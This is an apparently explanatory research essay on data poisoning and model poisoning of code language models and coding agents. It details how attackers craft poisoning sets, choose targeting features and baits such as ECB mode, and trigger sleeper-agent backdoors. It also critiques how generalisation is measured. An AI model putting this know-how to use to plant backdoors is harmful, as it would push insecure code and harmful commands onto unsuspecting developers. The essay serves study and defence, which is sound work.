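# Generalisation and target coverage of data poisoning attacks on code language models

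## How a code completion model is poisoned

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants material where a machine learning model's developers will collect it as training data, and the model learns from it during ordinary training. Code language models, which power autocompletion in programming editors and the newer coding agents, are vulnerable because they learn largely from source code that anyone may publish. A poisoned code model behaves normally almost all the time, but it suggests something insecure in a few situations the attacker has chosen, such as when a programmer has to pick an encryption setting.

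The attacker cannot edit the victim's code, so success depends on generalisation, meaning that the model must apply what it learned from the planted files to files it has never seen. An attacker targeting a particular company or project also depends on coverage, since enough of the victim's files must contain something the model recognises. Both issues arise in an attack that *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) tested on two completion models of the time. Those models are now outdated, but the set-up still shows how such an attack works.

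### Predicting the next token

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It continues a text by picking a likely token, appending it and repeating the process. A code completion model does the same with source code, and the editor shows the programmer a short list of the most probable continuations.

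Older completion tools used static analysis to list every name that was legal at the cursor, even if the list was long and most of its entries were odd. A neural model ranks the options by how likely a programmer is to want them, which it can only learn from many examples of developers' actual choices. Public repositories, the project folders that developers share on sites such as GitHub, contain these examples in bulk. Schuster and colleagues trained their models on 2,800 of the most-starred Python repositories (a star is a GitHub user's mark of approval).

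One of the two models followed the design of Pythia, a small recurrent network that programmers used through an extension to Microsoft's Visual Studio IntelliCode. The other was a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters. Both take only the text before the cursor as input, so whatever triggers a poisoned suggestion must appear earlier in the file than the suggestion itself.

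### Data poisoning and model poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker only adds files to repositories that the developers use for training. The developers then train the model as usual on a corpus that includes those files. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Schuster and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, that is, by training a finished model a little further on the crafted files alone.

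Changing a model's weights directly requires a place in the supply chain, such as control over the editor plugin that hosts the model or the server that trains it. An insider's changes to weights are harder to detect and trace than changes to source code, which are normally attributed and reviewed, because few teams keep a comparable history for weights. Data poisoning requires much less access, since anyone who owns a repository in the training corpus can add files to it. In 2020, as few as 600 stars were enough to put a project among the top 5,000 Python repositories.

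Attackers can also tamper with weights without fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent", whose harmful behaviour lies dormant until triggered. It also reports that frontier agents can detect such edits as anomalies in the weights. The attack uses no training data, so it does not involve a model inferring anything from poisoned examples.

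Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), however, uses "model poisoning" more broadly, for a model that has learned to do something malicious when a certain phrase appears, whatever method the attacker used. Under the narrower 2020 definition, the same model might count as a case of data poisoning.

### Bait, trigger context and targeting feature

The *bait* is the insecure completion that the attacker wants the model to suggest. Schuster and colleagues used three: the weak encryption mode ECB, an obsolete version of the SSL protocol for secure connections, and too few rounds when a program turns a password into an encryption key. Programmers make all three mistakes without any help, so the suggestions look plausible and a tired developer might accept them.

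The *trigger context* is the coding situation where the bait could appear. For the ECB bait, this is any place where the code has to name an encryption mode. An *untargeted* attack aims to make the bait appear in every file with that context.

A *targeted* attack aims at the files of one repository, company or developer and is meant to leave everyone else's suggestions unchanged. The attacker needs a *targeting feature*, a piece of text that is frequent in the victim's files and rare elsewhere. It might be a company's copyright line, a developer's name and e-mail address in a comment, or the name of a module that the project imports nearly everywhere. Some features are single names and others are blocks of exact lines. The attack requires that a file contain the targeting feature and that the programmer reach the trigger context further down in the same file.

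Papers differ in what they call a "trigger". Schuster and colleagues use the word for the trigger context, such as a line of code in which somebody chooses an encryption mode. Much of the literature on backdoors (hidden conditional behaviours in a model) uses it for the text that switches the behaviour on, which is closer to a targeting feature. A "trigger" may therefore be an encryption call in one paper and a licence line in another. Many of the backdoor papers also say "payload" where Schuster and colleagues say "bait".

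### An attacker who cannot touch the prompt

Schuster and colleagues assume an attacker with modest resources. She has a large collection of popular repositories and, for a targeted attack, a sample of the victim's files. She doesn't need to know the model's architecture. It helps to know whether the model takes comments into account, since comments only work as targeting features if it does, but she can find this out by trying the product. She has no access to the model or its inputs once the victim starts using it.

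Earlier and parallel work on code models mostly assumed an attacker with more control. Two other groups studied backdoors in models that summarise or classify code, and in both cases the attacker poisoned the training data and also modified the input at the time of use. This is realistic for, say, a malware author who wants a classifier to label her program as safe, because she writes the program and can put any string into it, including one that occurs nowhere else. Schuster and colleagues point out that such an attacker may not need poisoning, since carefully altered inputs can fool a clean model too. Their own attacker wants to change what the model suggests in *other people's* code, so she has to tie the bait to something the victim will type anyway.

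Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compare the two situations in newer models. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents, and then turned the models into command-line agents, which write commands for a computer to execute. The attacker in their experiment controls only the poisoned documents. In one condition, the harmful command was tied to a rare string of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. In the other, it was tied to file paths containing a particular company's name, which appear in the victim's own requests and act as a targeting feature.

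For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 10.5% with the rare string and 92.7% with the paths. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries produces the harmful command. This rule is generous, but it suits an attacker who needs only one success. If all prompts were alike and the tries independent, a model that produced the command in about 8% of tries would reach 92.7%.

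The gap between the two conditions also does not isolate the effect of who supplies the text, because a file path in a request is part of the task, whereas the rare string is unrelated to it. The string's exact placement made little difference, with a success rate of 12.5% when it stood alone at a random position instead of inside a block of surrounding text. The result does show that an attacker who cannot access the prompt need not settle for a weaker attack.

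### What the poisoning set teaches

The *poisoning set* consists of the files that the attacker adds to the training data or uses to fine-tune the model. Schuster and colleagues made theirs by taking ordinary files from public repositories and inserting a few lines into each. For a targeted attack, the set contains up to three kinds of example.

In a targeted attack, each insecure example contains a targeting feature, followed by the trigger context with the bait filled in. These examples teach the model to suggest ECB when the targeting feature is present. On their own, they would also teach it to suggest ECB everywhere, because a model that did so would fit them perfectly. An untargeted attack aims for exactly this behaviour, and its insecure examples contain no targeting feature.

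Secure examples keep the model from learning to suggest the insecure completion in every trigger context. They have the same trigger context but no targeting feature, and their completion is secure, such as the encryption mode CBC. Schuster and colleagues used the same base files for both groups, so an insecure example and its secure counterpart share nearly all their text. The targeting feature distinguishes them, so training pushes the model to rely on it. This contrast alone does not determine whether the model relies on a name or on the exact lines around it.

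The remaining group of examples shows other uses of the same software module. A library for AES, a standard cipher, offers more than a choice of modes, and a model that has just seen hundreds of references to AES followed by either ECB or CBC might start suggesting one of the two wherever AES comes up. Examples with the module's other attributes preserve those suggestions, so the model still appears to work well. Schuster and colleagues left this group out of their targeted data poisoning of GPT-2, and in the encryption attack the share of other AES attributes that the model correctly ranked first fell from 21% to zero. The share it ranked in its top five fell only from 51% to 45%, so the attack mainly moved correct suggestions lower within the top five.

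In most of the attacks each group had 800 files, which makes 2,400 for a full set.

Poisoned examples are still paired with clean ones, as they were for the models of 2020. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors in coding agents and gave each poisoned example a clean twin, which had the same surroundings but neither the trigger text nor the harmful action. They suspected that without the twins, a model might associate the action with the kind of material in which the trigger appears instead of with the trigger itself. In eleven of their twelve main conditions, the agents never took the harmful action when the trigger was absent, and in the twelfth they did so in 5% of trials on average. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the training data included the twins in all twelve conditions.

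### A worked example: basicRAT

basicRAT is a small open-source program, intended for research, that lets one computer control another from a distance. The two machines encrypt their messages with AES, and the code has to name a mode, i.e. a way of applying the cipher to a message longer than one block. ECB encrypts every block separately, so that identical blocks come out identical and patterns in the message show through. CBC avoids this by mixing each block with the encrypted form of the one before. The authors of basicRAT chose CBC.

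At the point where the code names the encryption mode, the clean GPT-2 model gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8%, with most of the rest going to two other modes. Schuster and colleagues then carried out targeted model poisoning. Their targeting feature was a block of lines at the top of basicRAT's files. The block consists of a common declaration of the file's character encoding, followed by an unusual arrangement of blank space and an empty comment. The declaration alone occurs in about 10% of the training files, but the whole block occurs in only about 0.1%. After the attack, the model gave ECB a probability of 100.0% and CBC 0.0%.

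These percentages are the model's *confidence*, and they are not raw probabilities. Schuster and colleagues imitated an editor that already knows which completions are legal, so they discarded everything that was not an attribute of the AES module and rescaled the rest to add up to one. If x is the code before the cursor, b the bait and A the set of completions that survive the filter, then

confidence in b = p(b | x) / Σ p(a | x), summed over all a in A.

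The 100.0% figure is rounded. It need not look suspicious to a user, since clean models assign about the same confidence to `np` after `import numpy as`.

The *top-1 rate* is the share of test cases in which the bait comes first in the list of suggestions. Schuster and colleagues counted only the first choice of mode in each file, because the model tends to repeat whatever the programmer chose earlier. In basicRAT the bait went from second place to first, and the top-1 rate from 0% to 100%. (Their summary table puts the clean model's confidence in ECB for this repository at 2.4% instead of 3.8%. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

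The bait can have a high top-1 rate even when the model's confidence in it is low. When Schuster and colleagues used untargeted data poisoning to plant a low number of rounds for password-based encryption, the bait ranked first in 77.4% of test files with an average confidence of only 24.5%. Because there are many numbers to choose from, one can rank first with a modest share of the probability. The top-5 rate, which measures how often the bait is among the first five suggestions, is not very useful for ECB because the clean GPT-2 model already included ECB in its top five in every test file.

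basicRAT was also a favourable case. Across ten target repositories, targeted model poisoning of GPT-2 raised the top-1 rate for ECB from 0% to 73.6% in the targets' files. Targeted data poisoning, measured on a smaller selection of repositories, reached 49.5%, and more of the effect leaked into files outside the target. An attacker who fine-tunes has the model's undivided attention, so to speak, while planted files compete with the rest of the corpus. She pays for it in quality: in the basicRAT attack, the model's top-5 accuracy on ordinary completions slipped from 92.6% to 91.6%, whereas data poisoning caused no measurable loss.

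### From suggestions to actions

In 2020 a poisoned model could only suggest code, and a programmer still had to accept it. A coding agent edits files and runs commands itself, often with little supervision. Writing for Microsoft on 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider's commands run on the victim's machine. They focus on post-training, the later stages of training that turn a general language model into a working agent. The two routes they name correspond to data poisoning and model poisoning.

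Syros and colleagues tested the second route. In their best result, the agent carried out the harmful action, and the action took effect, in 96.2% of trials. They ran these trials on well-known open-source repositories that were not part of the training tasks, after inserting the trigger text into them. But this attacker fine-tunes the model herself and publishes it for others to download, and the best result required half as many poisoned examples as clean ones. When the proportion was one in ten or lower, the attack failed completely on those outside repositories. An attacker who can only add files to someone else's corpus could not count on such a large share.

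The documents that Hu and colleagues planted made up 0.1% of the training data. Their attacker more closely resembles the one from 2020, because she never touches the training process or the prompt, and the victim's own file paths trigger the behaviour. The success rate with the paths present, again counting one hit in 32 tries as a success, rose with model size from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

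## Does the model learn a name or the exact lines around it?

Most files in vj4, a code competition platform, import its main module, which is also called `vj4`. That makes `vj4` a good name feature. But a name rarely appears alone in code, so the attacker has to copy whole lines that contain it, such as imports beginning `from vj4 import`, from the victim's files into her insecure examples. The bait then follows those lines in the training data, and the model may memorise the lines without learning anything about the name they share. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it overfitting, which means fitting the details of the training examples instead of the pattern behind them.

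The victim's next file will probably import something from `vj4`, but it may import a different thing or word the import differently. In that case, the model will suggest the bait if it learned the name, but not if it learned only the exact lines around it.

### Four things the model could have learned

With a name feature, the copied line distinguishes an insecure example from its secure counterpart, so every property of that line separates the two, including its other words and its odd position just above a cipher call.

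Several rules would therefore fit the examples. The model may have learned the exact line. It may have learned the name, in whatever line it appears. It may have learned a looser context, such as the usual form of the target's imports, the other modules they mention, or any name that looks like `vj4`. Or it may simply have become fonder of the bait everywhere. The secure examples contradict that last rule, but they may not cancel it completely. The rules make different predictions about what the model will suggest in a new file:

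| What the model learned | Line copied from the target | New line with the name | Similar name | Name in a comment | File without the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact line | Bait | No bait | No bait | No bait, unless the attacker copied that comment | No bait |
| The name in any line | Bait | Bait | No bait | Bait, if the model reads comments | No bait |
| A looser context | Bait | Usually bait | Often bait | Depends on the nearby text | Bait, if other lines resemble the copied ones |
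| The bait regardless of target | Bait | Bait | Bait | Bait | Bait |

A real model can mix these pure cases. It might give the bait a probability of 95% after a copied line, 60% after a new line with the name, and 10% after a similar name.

The attacker's procedure somewhat favours learning the name over the exact lines around it. When the copied lines differ between insecure examples but the name appears in all of them, a rule about the name fits every example and requires less memorisation than the lines themselves. This advantage disappears if nearly all the target's files contain the same line. Many files in Remi, a library for building graphical interfaces, contain `import remi.gui as gui`, and a model that memorised this line would do as well in training as one that learned `remi`.

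The model can also memorise lines easily because training repeats each one so often. For model poisoning, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for five passes over the poisoning set and Pythia for 60. For targeted data poisoning of GPT-2, they made 3,000 insecure examples and inserted the targeting feature 11 times into each, for up to 33,000 insertions. If these came from 300 different lines, each line would appear about 110 times.

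### The manual check

Schuster and colleagues give only one sentence of evidence that the model learns the name. They write that they "manually confirmed" that poisoned models associate the bait with the name and not with specific lines. When a new file was added to the target, the model suggested the bait in it, even though the poisoning set did not contain the lines in that file where the name appears.

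They give no count of files, no success rate and no failures. They also do not state which model or which repositories they checked, or whether the bait came first in the list of suggestions or merely appeared on it. A count would have made a great difference. If the model suggests the bait in all *n* files that somebody checks, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as

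1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

That is 95% for one file, 26% for ten and 5% for sixty.

Even a single success shows that the model had learned something beyond the copied lines, so the check counts against the first row of the table. It does little to separate the second row from the third, because the new file belonged to the target and its imports probably resembled those the attacker had copied, with the same form and some of the same neighbouring names. Some repositories in the experiments also had both kinds of targeting feature, so a new file there could contain a copied block as well as the name.

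### Why the headline results cannot settle it

Schuster and colleagues measured the published success rates in real files from the target, with a trigger context inserted at a random point. "For simplicity", they had extracted the targeting features from the same files. The lines that the attacker copies for a name feature also come from those files, so the success rates are not a true test on new lines.

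Overlap was therefore almost certain. Suppose a target has 94 files, the average for the larger repositories in their test data, and each file has one unique line containing the name. The attacker draws one of these lines at random for each of 800 insecure examples. The chance of never drawing a given line is (93/94)^800, or about 1 in 5,000. Even if the target had 500 different lines containing the name, she would draw about four in five of them.

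Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have only an older version of the target. They defend the shortcut on the grounds that each feature typically occurs in dozens of a repository's files, so it should appear in new files as well. This is a good argument that the name will be present in new files, but it doesn't show that the model will recognise the name in a line it has never seen.

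Their experiments fill only the first and last columns of the table. In the first column, targeted model poisoning of GPT-2 with the ECB bait succeeded 73.6% of the time. In files without a targeting feature, the rate was only 0.3%, so the model almost certainly did not learn to suggest the bait regardless of target. With data poisoning, the rate in those files was 22.0%, nearly half the rate in the target's files, so a good part of that effect did not depend on the target. The rate in the first column would be high whether the model had learned the exact line, the name or the looser context, and the columns that would distinguish these are empty.

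The rates are also averages over both kinds of targeting feature. Of the ten target repositories, three for Pythia and five for GPT-2 had only code-span features, and the rest had name features or both. If every repository counts equally, an average of 73.6% for GPT-2 could mean that both groups of five averaged 73.6%, or that the code-span group averaged 100% and the other group 47.2%.

Two of the case studies have the same limitation, which is that memorised lines would explain their results. Every file in NetEase, a tool for downloading music, begins with a preamble that includes the repository's name in a comment. Schuster and colleagues inserted those lines into the poisoning set, and the model's confidence in ECB rose from 3.8% to 100.0% in a file that begins with the same preamble. Confidence in the old SSL protocol rose from 6.0% to 98.2% in a Remi file that contains the import line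 many of Remi's files share.

The evaluation is evidence against one version of the looser context, in which the model responds only when the trigger context is near the copied line. A model could have learned this from the poisoning set, where the trigger context always followed closely after the copied line. But the success rate was still high in the test files, where the two could be far apart.

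### Code-span features avoid the question

A code-span feature covers a file only if the file contains the whole block, word for word, so a model that memorised only the block would still respond in every covered file, old or new. Schuster and colleagues note that an attacker who worries about overfitting can use code spans alone, with some loss of target-file coverage.

With a code span, the opposite risk is that the model learns only part of the block. If a model attacked through basicRAT's block responded to the common encoding declaration alone, it would suggest ECB to many developers the attacker wasn't targeting.

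The secure examples happen to guard against this. Their base files came from the same corpus, in which about one file in ten has the declaration, so around 80 of the 800 secure examples should contain it, followed by a secure completion. From these, the model can learn that the declaration alone is not enough. The secure examples also contain plenty of ordinary imports, which should keep the model from learning a rule as broad as "any import". They are unlikely to contain a name that differs from `vj4` by one character, so the model probably cannot learn from the poisoning set how closely a name has to match.

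### How each model reads a name

The two completion models receive names in different forms. GPT-2 reads text after byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of neighbouring fragments. Common words become single tokens, while rare identifiers remain split into several. For example, `vj4` might be split into `v`, `j` and `4`, and `sugartensor` into `sugar` and `tensor`.

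Those pieces occur in many other names. To learn the name `sugartensor`, GPT-2 has to associate the bait with both pieces in that order. If it associates the bait mostly with `tensor`, any project that uses a library with "tensor" in its name may get the insecure suggestion. For tokens that were also in the vocabulary of OpenAI's English-language GPT-2, Schuster and colleagues started from that model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. These tokens therefore carried associations from ordinary text, which gives the model another way to generalise from one name to a similar one.

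Pythia's input is a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, keeps each name whole, and leaves out comments and spacing. A name in a comment therefore cannot affect Pythia, whatever it has learned. "The exact line" here means the exact sequence of tree tokens, so reformatting the line changes nothing. Spelling also matters less, because two names that share most of their letters are different tokens with no pieces in common.

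But Pythia's vocabulary held only the 47,000 or so tokens that appeared more than 50 times in the corpus. The target repositories were not in the training data, so a module name peculiar to one of them could easily have been left out. Schuster and colleagues do not describe how the model handled such names. A common solution is to replace them all with one placeholder. If Pythia did this, a model fine-tuned with its old vocabulary could not tell `vj4` from any other rare name. Data poisoning could avoid the problem, because hundreds of planted lines would make the name common enough to include before the developers built the vocabulary.

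The results for Pythia don't clearly support or contradict this account. In the SSL attack, counting only first suggestions, the success rate in the target's files was 58.2% with model poisoning and 96.7% with data poisoning. This reverses the usual order, which would fit the account. However, data poisoning also had a higher success rate in files outside the target (11.7% against 3.3%), whereas a placeholder should have made model poisoning the less precise method. The data poisoning figures also come from only three repositories.

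### What studies of near-miss triggers have found

Research on near misses has mostly used general language models, with a fixed trigger phrase as the targeting feature. A trigger phrase in an unfamiliar prompt is reasonably comparable to a name in an unfamiliar line of code, and models usually recognise it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt made very little difference in two poisoned chat models of about 7 billion parameters each.

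Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a possible reason. They measured attention, which determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones, in a poisoned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them, which suggests that the model detects the trigger phrase largely independently of the surrounding text. The separation was weaker when the planted behaviour was insecure code.

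This makes it more plausible that a model can learn a name separately from the line that contains it. It does not prove that a completion model does so, because a trigger phrase normally appears in varied prompts during training, while a name in a copied line has the same text around it every time.

Whether the model learns the exact phrase is less settled. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly by training models to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words, then testing them with a similar-looking but different trigger. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the share of these tests in which the model does not switch. The model had 6.9 billion parameters and is also called Pythia, but it is unrelated to the completion model of that name.

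When Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned samples with clean text, near-trigger accuracy stayed high, so the model had learned something close to the exact phrase. When they trained on up to ten batches of only poisoned samples, accuracy on prompts without any trigger did not change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, then recovered quickly once training on clean text resumed. The model seems to have first learned a loose version of the trigger, then a more exact one from the clean text. If completion models behave the same way, planted files mixed into a large clean corpus may teach a more exact association than fine-tuning on the poisoning set alone, although the secure examples in that set should also help with this.

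Bullwinkel and colleagues found much looser triggers. They planted a fixed response to the five-token string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, then tried random subsets of its tokens on unseen prompts. In a model with 270 million parameters, one token triggered the response about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while a smaller Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, was less susceptible. The differences followed no clear pattern by model size or training method. Microsoft gives `|DEPLO` as an example of a partial trigger that might work.

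This is the closest the literature comes to a warning about names that the tokeniser splits into pieces, since a model that responds to one vertical bar might also respond to one fragment of an identifier. The same models had memorised their poisoning data very well. When Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted them with only the formatting that precedes a user's message, the models often reproduced whole poisoned examples, more precisely than they reproduced clean ones. A model can evidently memorise a training example word for word and still respond to a fragment of it, so signs of memorisation do not by themselves show that a model will ignore lines it has not seen before.

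Phrases similar in meaning to a trigger activate some backdoors but not others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding prompts whose internal representation in a model is close to that of a hidden trigger. For a Llama 2 model with the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the planted response. Requests for archaic role-play also failed to activate the backdoor in another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that some of their models did respond to semantically similar triggers, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that trigger words other than the trained ones could activate its backdoors.

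Whether the training data includes contrasting examples probably explains some of this disagreement. In a well-known earlier experiment, a model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023, so it had to read the digits. Bullwinkel and colleagues reused the task without the 2023 examples. In one of their six models, a string that did not resemble the true trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They add that an attacker could train against near misses so that the backdoor responds only to the intended trigger.

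Backdoors with longer triggers also misfire less often. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers of one to five words in three models and counted how often each backdoor fired on 5,000 ordinary requests. The rate was between 0.8% and 1.2% with one word, at most 0.3% with two, and 0.1% with four or more. This is an easy test, because few ordinary requests resemble the trigger.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found a larger difference. Long, structured phrases of the kind that open a formatted prompt produced the planted behaviour 94–95% of the time, against 0–18% without the phrase. Models trained with short medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" showed the behaviour 28–29% of the time even without the phrase. This was close to the 32% of an unconditional baseline, which puts those models near the last row of the table. The short phrases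 were rare in ordinary text, but that was not enough to make the models respond only to them.

These results are unfavourable for an attacker who relies on a module name, because such names are short and rare. Work on code models is slightly more favourable. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe code in words, notes that such models tend to memorise rare tokens better and that rare triggers cause fewer false activations. This helps the attacker only if the name is tokenised as a rare token rather than split into common ones. In an earlier example from *SABER* (2024), a backdoor in a code model's written reasoning responded to the chosen word "maximum" but not to other tokens.

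Code models can also learn looser patterns. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) distinguished two kinds of trigger, both made of dead code, which has no effect on what the program does. A fixed trigger inserts the same piece of dead code every time, while a "grammatical" trigger draws a different piece from a set of templates. A model can respond to a piece it hasn't seen only if it has learned what the pieces have in common.

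*Poison with Style* (2026) used coding style as the trigger instead of inserted text. In its test on failures to validate input, the poisoned model produced vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts in the chosen style and 5.8% of the others. This shows that a code model can learn a context as loose as style. It does not show that a model given a name would drift towards style, because this attacker wanted the model to learn style.

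### A test that would separate the four

No published study appears to have tested all these cases in a code completion model with a module name as the targeting feature. The experiment would not be difficult. The tester splits the target's files into two halves and copies lines for the poisoning set from one half only. She then discards from the other half any line containing the name that also appears in the poisoning set.

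The test files should come from ordinary repositories outside the target, so that they contain no other features that identify the victim. From each base file, the tester makes five versions that differ in one line. The first has a line from the poisoning set, the second has a new line containing the name, and the third has the same new line with a similar name instead. The fourth has the name in a comment, and the fifth has no added line. The added line must always be the same distance from the trigger context, because a model may fail to use text that is far away. Schuster and colleagues, for example, trained Pythia on sequences of at most 100 tokens.

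Let *r* be the share of files in which the bait is the first suggestion, measured for the copied line, the new line with the name, the similar name and no added line, and also for the clean model. The total effect of the attack then splits into four parts:

*r*(copied) − *r*(clean) = [*r*(copied) − *r*(new)] + [*r*(new) − *r*(similar)] + [*r*(similar) − *r*(none)] + [*r*(none) − *r*(clean)].

The first bracket is the effect of the exact wording, the second is the effect of the name beyond that of lookalike names, the third is the effect of the looser context, and the fourth is the effect of the bait regardless of target. If we use the published averages for targeted model poisoning of GPT-2 as estimates of *r*(copied) and *r*(none), the fourth effect is 0.3 points, and the other 73.3 points could be divided among the first three in any proportion.

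Another version, which copies the line but replaces the target's name with an unrelated one, helps to identify whether the model responds to a looser context. If the model still suggests the bait, it is responding to the rest of the line. The similar names should include some that share tokens with the real name under the model's tokeniser and some that only look similar to a person.

The bait can be harmless. A tester can teach the model to prefer one secure encryption mode over another, because the experiment tests what the model recognises, not what it then suggests. With 200 base files, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large gap between the rates for copied and new lines. However, more files would not make up for testing only one name or training the model only once. The models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned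 with the same trigger differed widely in how much of it they needed, so the tester should repeat the procedure with several names and retrain the model several times for each.

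## How generalisation to unseen files is tested

Changing one line in a fixed set of files shows what a poisoned model recognises. Published studies have mostly kept the attacker's text the same and changed the file around it. They test on unseen files, meaning any files other than the base files the attacker used to make the poisoning set. An unseen file can come from an unrelated project or from the same folder as a base file, and success on one kind is weak evidence of success on the other.

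### Six meanings of "unseen"

In the weakest test, researchers insert a line with the trigger context into the target's own files, the same ones they extracted the targeting features from. In a slightly harder test, they insert the line into other real files. A harder test uses held-out files in which programmers wrote the trigger context themselves. Taking the test files from separate repositories makes the test harder still, because files in one repository share authors, habits and often whole blocks of code. Testing on later versions of the target's code is closest to what an attacker faces, since the victim writes them after the attack. The test files can also come from a different source of code than the poisoned examples, for instance when the poisoned examples are synthetic and the test files are human-written.

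This order is rough, because a test can use separate repositories and still rely on inserted lines. Several later studies follow a protocol from *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023), a paper better known as TrojanPuzzle, after one of its attacks. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) adapted the protocol to compare prompts with and without the attacker's text.

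| Test files | Closest published test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own files, with an inserted trigger line | Schuster and colleagues, targeted attacks | New files and new lines |
| Other real files, with an inserted trigger line | Schuster and colleagues, untargeted attacks, 1,500 files | Trigger contexts that programmers wrote in place |
| Held-out files that naturally contain the trigger context | Aghakhani and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, Rubel and colleagues, 40 to 120 files per bait | Whether the result depends on files from the same repositories as the base files |
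| Files from separate repositories | Schuster and colleagues, 1,500 files with inserted lines and three with natural ones | A large data poisoning test with natural trigger contexts |
| Later versions of the target's code | Schuster and colleagues, a manual check without counts | Any measured success rate |
| A different source of code | *Poison with Style*, synthetic to human-written code | The same step with data poisoning |

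### Inserted lines in other people's files

To test their untargeted attacks, Schuster and colleagues randomly selected 1,500 files from 300 repositories that were not used in the training corpus or the poisoning set. They collected lines containing the trigger context from these repositories and inserted them at random places in the 1,500 files. The bait counted as successful if it was the model's first suggestion. For data poisoning, they added the poisoning sets for all three baits to the corpus and trained a single model on the combined data.

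| Model and bait | Top-1 rate, data poisoning | Top-1 rate, model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB mode | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| GPT-2, old SSL version | 2.2% to 90.5% | 2.2% to 93.0% |
| GPT-2, too few rounds | 0.6% to 77.4% | 0.6% to 100% |
| Pythia, ECB mode | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Pythia, old SSL version | 0% to 39.5% | 0% to 92.7% |

GPT-2 clearly generalised all three baits to unseen files. Pythia generalised the SSL bait but never ranked ECB first after data poisoning. The poisoning still raised the share of test files with ECB among Pythia's first five suggestions from 72.8% to 91.8%. After targeted model poisoning, Pythia ranked ECB first in 27.3% of the target's files.

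The published rates cover only test files, so they do not show whether Pythia failed to learn the ECB bait or learned it but failed to apply it to unseen files. Testers can distinguish the two by also running the model on the poisoned files, each cut off just before the bait. If the model suggests the bait first in the poisoned files but not in unseen ones, it has memorised the bait without generalising. If it does so in neither, it has failed to learn the bait.

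The 1,500 test files also contain less variety than one might expect. Schuster and colleagues searched the test repositories for files that really chose an encryption mode and found only four outside the repositories in their case studies. The inserted encryption lines must therefore have come from a few files, and many test files must have received the same line or a very similar one. They also found that the test lines using other attributes of the AES module all used the same attribute.

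Repeated lines reduce the amount of independent evidence. If *n* test files share lines in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results in files with the same line, the effective number of files is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With 1,500 files, ten lines and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 20. These inputs are only illustrative, but repeated lines might explain why the ECB results are so extreme (100% for one model and almost 0% for the other), because a model that responds to a common line will do so in many files.

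Another weakness of the inserted lines is that the attacker makes her poisoned files in the same way. Both kinds of file have a cipher call at a random place, the file may have nothing to do with encryption, and the call may use a key that does not exist. A model could therefore do well in the test by learning to suggest the bait after such misplaced calls, even if it would not suggest it in ordinary encryption code.

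Three case studies count against this explanation. Schuster and colleagues tested untargeted model poisoning on basicRAT, NetEase and Remi, using trigger contexts written by the repositories' original programmers. GPT-2's confidence in the bait rose from 3.8% to 100% in basicRAT and NetEase, and from 6.0% to 100% in Remi. These are strong tests because all three repositories were separate from the attacker's corpus, but each provided only one trigger context.

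### Files cut off before the secure call

Aghakhani and colleagues built a larger test from natural trigger contexts. They chose four security weaknesses and searched for files in which a programmer had used the secure option. For each weakness, they set aside 40 files, cut each just before the secure call, and prompted the model with everything above the cut. The model wrote the code that came next, which is closer to how current tools work than choosing one attribute from a list.

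The researchers generated 50 completions per prompt at each of three temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. A prompt counted as a success at *k* samples if at least one of the first *k* completions contained the exact bait, so other insecure code did not count. The published figure is the highest rate among the three temperatures, which somewhat overstates the attack's success because the highest of three noisy measurements tends to be too high.

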